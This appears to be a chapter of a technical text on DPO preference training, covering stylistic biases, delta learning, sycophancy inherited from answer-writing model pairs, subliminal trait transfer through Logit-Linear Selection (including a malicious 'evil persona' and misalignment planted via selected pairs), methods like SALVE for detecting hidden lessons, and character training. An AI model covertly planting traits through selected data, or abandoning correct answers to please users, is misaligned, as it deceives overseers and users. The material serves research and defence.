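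A DPO model's preferences can still differ from its judge's. The same study tested the implicit reward of Zephyr, whose training labels came from GPT-4. On a scale where 50% means no preference, Zephyr's reward scored 72% for exclamation marks, 58% for links and 50% for lists. It scored only 37.5% for bold text, 26.5% for emojis and 21% for an affirmative tone, although GPT-4 favors all three. One likely reason is that a model can learn a judge's preference for emojis only from pairs in which one answer has more emojis than the other.

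### Learning from the gap between weak answers

Canceling the features that two answers share can also help, because it can remove their shared faults. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is better than what the model already writes. Their earlier results on headings and on weak UltraFeedback answers fit this hypothesis.

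A small example with invented numbers shows how preference pairs can improve a model that is already more skilled than the writers of both answers. The first number in each bracket is skill and the second is some bad habit. The model is at (3, 1), the writer of the chosen answers is at (2, 5), and the writer of the rejected answers is at (1, 5). Imitating the better writer would lower the model's skill and worsen its habit. The difference between the writers is (1, 0), because both have the habit to the same degree, and adding that difference to the model moves it to (4, 1). Real writers don't share their faults so exactly, but Geng and colleagues proved for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, that learning from the difference between two weak teachers can still improve a strong student with high probability.

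They also tested the idea on arithmetic word problems, and RLHF Book's *From Research to Practice* summarises the results. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, solved 76.0% of the problems. The chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which solved 75.7%, and the rejected answers came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which solved 44.4%. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the student's score to 70.3%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5%.

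In another experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. These differences are small, but they are in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

Preference pairs cost less to make when small models write them. For Tülu 3's original preference data, large models answered some 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, had the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 write every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter version write every rejected one, and used no judge. Their model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. They also compared several other pairs of models and found that, as long as the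 chosen answers were not much worse than the starting model's, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

Olmo 3 7B uses this recipe on a large scale. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's DPO data as 125,000 delta learning pairs, 125,000 pairs selected with GPT-4.1 from the answers of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer in the delta learning pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one.

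### Flattery that no pair contains

Large and small models differ in more than quality, and DPO can pass on the other differences. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They challenged each answer with 11 objections, such as a demand that the model admit a mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

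| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12% |
| SFT, then DPO on the full mixture | 32% |
| SFT, then DPO on the delta learning pairs | 35% |
| SFT, then DPO on the same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The pairs do not directly train the model to give way to a user. Only 4% come from conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 examples in which a user makes a factual correction. In those, the user typically asks for missing facts, and both answers supply them.

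The sycophancy probably comes from the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the formula by Pan and colleagues implies that DPO rewards any habit that is more common in the model that wrote the chosen answers. Let $s_C$ and $s_R$ be the rates at which the chosen and rejected models agree sycophantically. Qwen3-32B does so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ is 3.1 when Qwen3-32B writes the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models, and this log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models agreed sycophantically.

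Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the log-ratio partly measures the difference in size between the models that wrote the responses. Some other effect of that difference could also contribute. The run with reversed labels still makes it hard to attribute the result to the prompts or to DPO training in general, since both were the same in the two runs.

Six other preference losses, including IPO, ORPO and SimPO, raised sycophantic agreement at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Drawing answers from many models seems to weaken the effect. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected also gave less than half the increase, and the official DPO stage of Tülu 3, which used a large pool of models, slightly reduced sycophantic agreement. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's answers with ones from Qwen3-32B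 and Qwen3-0.6B, sycophantic agreement more than doubled.

### Pairs that are too hard for the model

A clear and correctly labelled pair can still be a bad choice. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded when models learned to rank each of 300 test pairs correctly, counting a pair as learned once its implicit reward margin rose above 0.4 and stayed there. Models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs with different training data and across sizes from 2 to 9 billion parameters, so some pairs are consistently harder to learn than others.

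Checking every pair after every step would be slow, so they used a faster measure of difficulty. They split the dataset in half, trained on one half with DPO, and measured the loss on each pair in the other half. They averaged the losses over three such splits and discarded the pairs with the highest loss, which for UltraFeedback meant half the dataset. Training on the rest raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% over standard DPO, and the method also beat R-DPO and SimPO.

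Mostly reversed labels do not explain why the hardest pairs lower performance. When the researchers switched the labels on the hardest 40% of one dataset, performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. The labels could still be close to random, since switching random labels leaves them random. Tests on three sizes of Qwen 2.5 give better evidence for the researchers' own explanation, that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for the one with 14 billion. Larger models would have little reason to benefit from more pairs if the labels on those pairs were pure noise.

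DPO's weighting may add to the harm, because it favours the pairs that the model keeps ranking wrongly.

### Logit-Linear Selection

A model can also learn something from preference pairs that is unrelated to their subject. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning. For example, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to name owls as its favourite animal. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects from ordinary preference data using Logit-Linear Selection (LLS), a method that only chooses which existing pairs to keep.

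LLS starts from a system prompt $s$, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as one to love owls. A selector model $M$ then scores each pair by how much the system prompt shifts its preference towards the chosen answer:

$$\left[\log \frac{\pi_M(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi_M(y_l \mid x, s)}\right] - \left[\log \frac{\pi_M(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_M(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the selector gives the two answers log-probabilities of −50 and −48 without the system prompt, and −49.6 and −48.2 with it. The score is −1.4 − (−2) = 0.6, and the pair may be about tax law. Rearranging the terms gives

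$$\log \frac{\pi_M(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi_M(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_M(y_l \mid x, s)}{\pi_M(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is an implicit-reward margin with β = 1, in which the policy is the model with the system prompt and the reference model is the same model without it. LLS therefore keeps the pairs whose labels agree most strongly with the prompted model's implicit reward. DPO then trains a student, without any system prompt, to have a large margin on those pairs, and it can do this by behaving as if the prompt were there.

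A single preference pair contains almost no information about owls, but the small effects of many pairs add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by observing that, in language models, the log-probability of an answer is approximately a product of two vectors of around 10,000 dimensions, one for the system prompt and one for the question and answer. A system prompt then corresponds to a direction, and each preference pair points slightly towards or away from it.

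Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25,000 selected pairs each have a vector of length 1, with a component of 0.02 in the direction of owls and the rest random. The owl components add up to 500. The random parts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 158, spread over thousands of other directions. Real pairs also have components in common in other directions, such as general helpfulness.

A theorem establishes a version of this for DPO. If the student starts close to the selector and the regularity holds, a student whose loss on the selected pairs is near the minimum has margins that correlate with the prompted model's. The theorem does not guarantee that the student will copy the prompted model closely.

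*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a lecture by one of the researchers, describes the experiments. The researchers scored the pairs in the Tulu 2.5 preference dataset with OLMo 2 7B, kept the top tenth, and removed any directly related to the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | System prompt for scoring | Test, without the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Love of an animal | Bring up the animal in everything | Answers on general topics that mention it |
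| Another language | Speak only that language | Answers in that language |
| Evil persona | Rule as a despot and subordinate humanity | Answers that a judge model calls misaligned |

For the animal task, no remaining pair mentioned the animal, and for the language task, all the remaining pairs were in English. DPO still produced all three behaviours. One model's answer about personal budgets included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes". The subsets also produced the behaviours in students other than the selector. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides on the paper, lists such students for the animal and persona tasks, but for the language task it lists only the selector, OLMo 2 7B.

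Other groups have since reproduced the effect. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* describes training OLMo 2 1B on the 5% of preference pairs that ranked highest for a love of owls, using adapters, which are small add-ons to a frozen model. With larger adapters, the model put owls in its short stories more often. With SFT on number lists, the trend reversed, and the researchers don't yet know why.

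Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for sycophancy and another 25,000 for misalignment. DPO on each set increased the intended trait compared with a random subset of the same data. The model therefore learns the trait from the way the pairs are selected, and ordinary preference data does not necessarily teach it.

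LLS does not work on every dataset. Blank and colleagues used it to pick the most sycophantic delta learning pairs, but training on these raised sycophantic agreement hardly more than training on a random subset did. The same method worked on Tulu 2.5. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to be less effective when the examples in a dataset all point in similar directions, as they often do in SFT data. The same may be true of delta learning pairs, since the same two models wrote all of them.

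### Signals in the labels alone

The hidden signal can also come from the judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations for each number sequence, and a second copy acted as judge. The researchers measured how much a system prompt to love a particular animal raised the log-probability the judge gave each continuation. The continuation with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. This pair has the highest LLS score of all the pairs that the five continuations allow.

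They trained one student on these labels and another with the labels swapped, then asked both multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The second and third columns show the change in preference for the target animal relative to a control model. The other columns show the gap between the two students after one round of training and after a second round on new answers.

| Animal | DPO | DPO, labels swapped | DPO gap, rounds 1 and 2 | SFT gap, rounds 1 and 2 |
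|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3, 8.2 | 1.2, 1.9 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2, 9.6 | 2.3, 3.7 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4, 0.2 | 1.4, 1.9 |

DPO had a strong effect for cats and lions and almost none for pandas. Over repeated rounds of DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals. Magistrali and colleagues say that the signal strengthens over repeated rounds, but it did so only with SFT.

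They also describe the labels as carrying one bit per pair, but the judge contributes more than that here. It picks the top and bottom of five continuations, which is a choice among 20 possibilities, or about 4.3 bits. The setup also requires access to the judge's probabilities. When the prompted judge instead compared two answers and named its favourite, as judge models normally do, the student trained on its labels for cats liked cats less than the student trained on swapped labels. The evidence for a hidden channel in everyday judging is therefore weak.

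The number of pairs may explain some of the unevenness, since the researchers trained on at most 30,000. In a related test in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a model with the trait wrote the chosen number lists and an ordinary model wrote the rejected ones. DPO had almost no effect with about 26,000 pairs but reliably passed on the trait with about 250,000.

### Inspecting preference data

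Reading individual pairs can reveal a wrong label, an offensive answer, or a joke three times as long as the plain version, but not a slight tendency across the dataset. If the chosen answer is longer in 55% of pairs, someone who reads 20 pairs can expect 11 longer chosen answers instead of 10, a difference too small to notice. In 10,000 pairs, the expected excess is 500, which is ten standard deviations above chance. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), notes from Shetty's lecture, Syla and Li make the same point about showing a judge model a few examples, since each can look harmless while the dataset as a whole carries a strong signal.

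Length, headings and exclamation marks are easy to count across a whole dataset, but the Olmo 3 pairs contain no instances of sycophantic agreement to count. Blank and colleagues used a method that traces a behaviour to individual training examples, but removing up to 60,000 of the pairs it identified had only a weak effect. Measuring the two models that wrote the responses was more informative, because their own rates of sycophantic agreement predicted the trained model's rate fairly well.

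A trainer can also run DPO twice on a sample of the data, once with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels reversed the effect in both the headings experiment and the Olmo experiment. A trait that moves in opposite directions in the two runs must depend on how the chosen and rejected answers differ. The check covers only traits that someone thinks to measure.

Researchers have used two methods to look for traits that nobody has named in advance. In one, Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model for reasons to prefer each of two options, group the reasons into named dimensions such as "privacy" or "emotional depth", and find the direction in a text model's representations that corresponds to each dimension. The dimensions captured 14 to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines. For answers by language models, 15 dimensions captured only 6%, so most of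 the variation fell outside the named dimensions.

Hu and colleagues search for a system prompt that would explain the labels. Their method, SALVE, keeps the model frozen and uses gradient descent to find a list of vectors that lowers the DPO loss when used in place of a system prompt. These vectors are not readable, so SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. It builds the text sentence by sentence, and at each stage keeps the four versions with the lowest loss on a batch of training pairs.

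They tried SALVE on the pairs that LLS had selected for sycophancy and misalignment, with five models and three attempts each. A second language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training on the data would change behaviour. For almost every model, at least one attempt recovered a prompt that often led to correct guesses. On random pairs, the prompts were generic and the guesses were almost always wrong. One recovered prompt for misalignment described a malevolent AI whose purpose was to cause suffering. Another, for sycophancy, began with a promise to give only compliments but then contained judgmental remarks about carbs.

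A recovered prompt can therefore contain invented details, and a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent lesson. Hu and colleagues have so far tested SALVE only on data built to contain a hidden lesson. They suggest testing it next on data like Olmo 3's, where the lesson arose by accident.

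## Using DPO to give a model a style or character

DPO can teach habits the trainer wants through the same process that passes on unwanted ones. How hard this is depends on whether the trainer wants to change the model's style, persona or values. A style is a way of writing, such as a warm tone, short sentences or frequent jokes. A persona is a consistent character that keeps the same manner across subjects and when a user tries to make the model drop it. Values, as used here, show in how the model chooses between options that differ in substance, such as whether to help with a risky request or take a gamble.

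A model's style can change while its decisions stay the same. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids. The original model declined in one line. Versions with sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic characters also declined, but the sarcastic one suggested the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone.

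Readers can judge style from single answers, either by voting or by counting stylistic features. Testing a persona requires many answers and some pressure on the model to drop the role. Values can be tested only through choices that lead to different outcomes. Personality questionnaires record a model's descriptions of itself, which may not match its style or its choices.

### More human-like conversation

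Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train three chat models to sound more human. Llama 3 70B answered each question twice, once with instructions to sound natural and conversational and once with instructions to be formal and impersonal. The conversational reply was the chosen answer and the formal one was the rejected answer. Each model trained for one pass over the 10,884 pairs with β = 0.1, which took less than four hours on two GPUs. People then compared replies from the trained and original models and cast 2,000 votes for the more human-like one.

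| Model | Votes for trained version | Instruction following, before → after | Average change on five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6% | 74.1 → 65.0 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | 75.9 → 72.8 | +0.36 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 79.6% | 63.8 → 54.5 | +1.07 |

All three models kept their knowledge and reasoning ability but became worse at following explicit instructions. One possible reason is that the formal answers were also structured and precise, so training may have reduced those qualities along with the stiffness. Most of the voters were high-school students who were not native English speakers, so other readers might judge differently.

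The pairs taught more than tone, because they also rewarded the model for inventing personal experiences. In the paper's sample pair, the chosen answer recalls advice from a grandmother, while the rejected one explains that a language model has no personal experiences. Çalık and Akkus count the loss of such disclaimers as an improvement, and it does make the replies less mechanical. But a trainer who wants warmth without false memories needs pairs in which neither answer pretends to be a person.

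In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) tried to work out what makes a conversation seem human before training models on it. They started with 557 games of a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and guesses which is which. GPT-5 listed the features that distinguished the person from the machine, and the researchers condensed these into 16 statements, such as "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining." A weighted sum of GPT-5's ratings of these statements correctly identified whether a speaker was human 77% of the time. The researchers then used this sum to rank dialogues in which models played medical patients, and applied DPO to seven models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

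In a live test, 69 people played doctors and compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO with its original version and with GPT-4o-mini. The trained version won 61.8% of its comparisons, the original 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. Each rate combines results against both opponents, so these figures don't show how often the trained version beat the original. Every model received a prompt describing the patient, so the eight-point gain over the original is what DPO added to prompting.

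An explicit score lets a trainer see which features make a dialogue preferred in the pairs. Brevity had the largest weight and also changed most in the Qwen model. Oddly, natural phrasing, playful humour and follow-up questions all lower a dialogue's score, although GPT-5 had listed them as signs of a human speaker. All else equal, DPO on these pairs would make a model less idiomatic.

### Open Character Training

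Anthropic and OpenAI shape their assistants' characters during training but haven't published the full details. Maiya and colleagues built the first open implementation of this training. Their method starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

"Open Character Training" uses constitutions for 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, devoted to human flourishing, and deliberately malicious. It trains each persona into three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

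For each preference pair, the chosen answer came from a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, which played the character with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, the model being trained, answered the same prompt without those instructions, and its ordinary assistant reply became the rejected answer. Some prompts came from a general dataset, and others were new ones designed to bring out the character. The researchers ran DPO with β = 0.1, a small SFT term and an extra KL penalty.

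With these pairs, DPO pushes the student towards an exaggerated version of the teacher's style. Suppose the teacher is playful in 60% of its answers and the student in 20%. SFT on the teacher's answers would have a target of 60%, and by the formula of Pan and colleagues, so would DPO at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the student's rate by the tenth power of the ratio of the teacher's rate to the student's. This gives a weight of 0.2 × 3¹⁰, or about 11,800, for playful answers and 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0008, for the rest, so the best policy is playful practically all the time. A short run and the two extra terms in the loss keep the student well away from this point, but training still pushes it in that direction.

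Using different writers for the two answers in a pair, as in the Olmo 3 pairs, can also teach the model unintended habits. Çalık and Akkus avoided this by having one model write both answers.

After DPO, the model responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then train the model on these 12,000 texts with SFT. This stage, which they call introspection, is meant to add details of the character that the constitution leaves out. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

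### Which traits the models choose

Maiya and colleagues measured each model's character without asking it to describe itself. They gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, to rank the traits by how strongly each model preferred them.

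Before training, the three models had different preferences. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma enthusiastic and even anxious. Training with the loving constitution raised the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The test could also distinguish similar characters. The flourishing persona put more weight on ethics and was less sycophantic than the loving one, which was gentler and more contemplative.

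The constitutions describe only desired behaviour, but traits opposed to them, such as arrogance for the loving persona, also fell in the rankings. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. Elo scores are relative, so some traits had to fall when others rose, but the traits that fell furthest were the natural opposites of the desired ones, which supports their interpretation.

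The agreement between models is strong evidence that training gave them similar dispositions, but not that a human reader would recognise the intended character. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so its interpretation of "loving" affected both the training and the score. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend tests with human raters and other judges.

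The preferences in this test are mostly about how to answer. A model that chooses to be supportive rather than pedantic may give different advice, but the test doesn't check the advice.

### Staying in character

Maiya and colleagues compared character training with two methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. One puts the constitution in a system prompt, and the other, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it writes. They trained a classifier to recognise the 11 personas, then told each model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self.

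Models that relied on a system prompt often went back to a generic assistant's voice. Steering held up much better for Llama and Gemma but did poorly for Qwen. Character training had the highest average score across the models, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

A second test shows more clearly what DPO contributed. The original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The trained model therefore had to return to its character after a reply that was out of character. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of each persona's examples that the classifier found with how often its labels were right.

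| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone kept the character recognisable most of the time. Introspection added between 0.11 and 0.20, possibly because it included practice at longer conversations. The researchers didn't test SFT on the teacher's answers in place of DPO, so these results don't show that the rejected answers were necessary.

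They also had GLM 4.5 Air pick the more coherent of two answers and counted only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table shows how often the fully trained model won.

| Opponent | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

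It was hard to find the right strength for steering. When a user suggested that vaccines were a way for doctors to make money, the Llama steered to be sarcastic produced long strings of hyphenated words and capitals, while the trained one wrote clear but scornful prose. Gemma was already good at playing a character from a prompt, which may explain the much closer result in the first row.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on general ability, except with the malicious persona. Most benchmark scores for the loving and flourishing personas moved by less than four points, but Qwen's changed more. With the loving persona, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from 59.5 to 70.0.

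### From a character to its beliefs

All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) later applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from past eras as characters. They wanted to know whether a trained model would hold its character's outdated beliefs, such as that light travels through an invisible aether.

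They put a claim of this kind in the model's previous reply, then told the model that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. Llama defended the claim 62.3% of the time after character training and 14.2% of the time after SFT on answers written in character. When a later question depended on the claim, Llama reasoned from it 70.1% of the time after character training and 34.5% of the time after SFT. The smaller Qwen model defended its claims 41.6% of the time after character training.

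The SFT model answered in character 98.4% of the time when the researchers asked for its name, birthplace and occupation. Testing only these facts would have missed how readily it gave up the character's opinions.

Sturgeon and colleagues also used a truth probe, a simple classifier that separates true from false statements using the model's internal activations. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, character training raised Llama's scores for the outdated beliefs by 0.12 and SFT raised them by 0.05. The shift from character training is small, so the model's defence of a claim goes well beyond any change in how it represents the claim internally. The researchers caution that the probe may be measuring something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself.

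The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because the SFT version trained on 300 examples written by Claude Sonnet 4, while character training used DeepSeek V4 as the teacher and included introspection. Both versions also had a prompt describing the character during the tests. Even so, the results show that the method works beyond small models and that a persona can affect which claims a model stands by.

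### Thinking, feeling and making choices

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, tested DPO's effect on choices more directly. They used the Myers-Briggs personality test's distinction between Thinking, which stresses logic and consistency, and Feeling, which stresses empathy and personal values. Each of their 12,159 pairs contained one answer of each kind. They trained two versions of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one with the Thinking answers as chosen and the other with the Feeling answers as chosen. They used β = 1, a much stronger restraint than the usual 0.1.

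The models' ordinary abilities hardly changed. In 22 of 24 comparisons on mathematics, science and reading questions, accuracy moved by less than 1.2 points, and the largest change was a fall of 2.25 points. Their judgements and choices changed much more. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. The gap between the two versions was in the same direction in all four models.

| Behaviour | Original | Thinking | Feeling |
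|---|---|---|---|
| Labels an indirect reply "unclear" | 23.9% | 2.7% | 72.4% |
| Picks the machine with fewer past results | 74.3% | 84.2% | 31.3% |
| Asks for more information when recommending a film | – | 5.9% | 74.8% |
| Accepts a travel proposal | – | 39.0% | 18.8% |

Some of these changes affected accuracy. The Thinking versions of all four models were better at interpreting indirect replies, but the effect of Thinking on another test of interpretation varied by model. Benchmarks of general ability can therefore miss a change in judgement that matters for a particular task.

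Liu and colleagues then gave the trained models prompts asking for the opposite personality. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the trained model still differed from the original in the same direction as it had without the prompt. Training left a lasting tendency, but a prompt could still change behaviour a great deal, since the 73.9% counts a difference even if most of it disappeared. With a Thinking prompt, the Feeling version of Llama picked the machine with fewer past results 66.3% of the time, up from 31.3% and close to the original's 74.3%. In a choice between lotteries, the same prompt reversed the difference, taking the Feeling version's preference for the riskier option from 69.7% to 24.4%, compared with the original's 54.5%.

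The effects of a style can be hard to predict from its name. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared prompts, activation steering, SFT and DPO as ways to give models emotions and personality traits. They found that even joy could make a model more likely to accept false information, less careful about privacy and more biased in its preferences.

### What personality questionnaires measure

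Many studies check a trained personality with a questionnaire designed for people. The study by Liu and colleagues shows one weakness of this method. In one of their models, the share of Feeling answers rose from 63.0% to 82.6% with training, and to 93.5% with a prompt and no training. By this measure, the prompt produced the stronger personality, even though the trained tendency often persisted when a prompt asked for the opposite.

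In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether training gives a model the intended personality. They used 2,467 personal essays whose writers had been labelled high or low on each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Fine-tuning made the models' questionnaire answers about 15 to 33% less variable, but no more faithful to the intended profile. No model exactly reproduced more than three of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. Guessing would get one right on average, and a Gemma model that had not been fine-tuned also got three.

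Matching a whole profile is a severe test, because a model that got each trait right 70% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 17% of the time. The preference pairs were also poorly suited to the task. The chosen and rejected answers were essays by different people about different things, so most of the differences between them had nothing to do with personality. The result is therefore only weak evidence that DPO can't produce a character, though it is a good reason to distrust steady questionnaire answers as proof of one.

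### Preference pairs, good examples or a prompt

An open-ended request rarely has one best answer, so a model may learn more from a standard for comparing answers than from a single example to imitate. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on training a small language model, gives this as a reason to prefer DPO for writing. The reasoning applies well to humour or warmth, where a judge can say which of two answers is better but can't fully explain why.

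DPO can also help when a model plans the right style but doesn't write in it. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) reports this problem in a model trained with SFT to rewrite text in a character's voice. The model sometimes planned the right style in its written reasoning, then failed to use it in the reply. For DPO, the same model generated the rejected replies without the list of the character's typical words. Both answers in each pair contained the same reasoning, so the reasoning's gradients cancelled and training acted only on the reply.

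Direct comparisons don't show that DPO is generally better than other methods. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the fullest comparison in *BIG5-CHAT*. They built 100,000 short dialogues in which a speaker shows a high or low level of one Big Five trait, and used a response showing the opposite level as the rejected answer for DPO. *PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) trained small models with SFT on detailed character profiles, then with DPO. The table compares these results with those of the other studies. In cells with two numbers, the first is for high levels of a trait and the second is for low levels.

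| Study and measure | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, trait score from 1 to 5 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Li and colleagues, reasoning accuracy | 49.7% / 50.1% | 60.1% / 59.1% | 48.3% / 53.4% |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, intended emotion in free text | 87.3% | 73.5% | 57.8% |
| Meng and Chen, closeness to target profile out of 100 | – | 55.6 | 58.2, after SFT |
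| Sturgeon and colleagues, outdated claims defended | – | 14.2% | 62.3%, with introspection |

The first two rows compare SFT and DPO on Llama 3 70B, using the same dialogues. Both methods produced the trait scores equally well, but SFT preserved reasoning much better. The original model's average accuracy was 54.5%. The worst case was DPO for high neuroticism, which cut mathematics accuracy from 59.8% to 22.1%, while SFT left it at 59.4%. DPO's tendency to overshoot its examples may partly explain this. However, Li and colleagues found that in new situations, DPO produced language with more signs of the trait.

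The comparisons in the other rows are less controlled. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report the best run for each method, and their SFT and DPO runs used different datasets and lengths of training. Meng and Chen note that they did not test DPO alone. Adding DPO improved their score by 2.6 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.9 points for one with 3 billion, but they give no estimate of uncertainty for either gain.

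On this evidence, a prompt with a few examples is the better choice for a temporary mood. It was the most effective method in the study by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, and the user can change it at any time. Training makes more sense for a default character that should persist through a change of subject or an attempt to end the role-play. The experiment with headings suggests that SFT is safer when the aim is a particular amount of a feature, such as one joke per answer. DPO is more useful for removing a habit, such as a stock disclaimer, because the rejected answers can contain the habit.

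## Preferences that favour toxic, harmful or provocative answers

The DPO loss has no term for whether an answer is kind, true or safe. It depends only on which answer carries the label "chosen", so exchanging the labels on every pair reverses the lesson. If $m$ is a pair's margin under the original labels, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exchanged}} = -\log \sigma(-m)$$

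At the start of training the margin is zero, so the loss is 0.693 with either the original or the swapped labels, and the two gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who prefers A to B with probability σ(z) prefers B to A with probability σ(−z), so swapped labels look like the choices of a judge with the opposite rewards.

Opposite rewards don't lead to opposite behaviour, because both runs start from the same reference model. In the earlier example, the model answers the question about cats plainly 90% of the time, playfully 9% and with an insult 1%, and the rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

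| Best policy | Plain | Playful | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, β = 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| Exchanged labels, β = 1 | 96% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Original labels, β = 0.2 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |
| Exchanged labels, β = 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.07% | under 0.001% |

At β = 1, training on the original labels multiplies the odds of an insult relative to a plain answer by 7.4, and training on the swapped labels divides them by 7.4. A user would hardly notice the decrease, because the model almost never insulted anyone before training.

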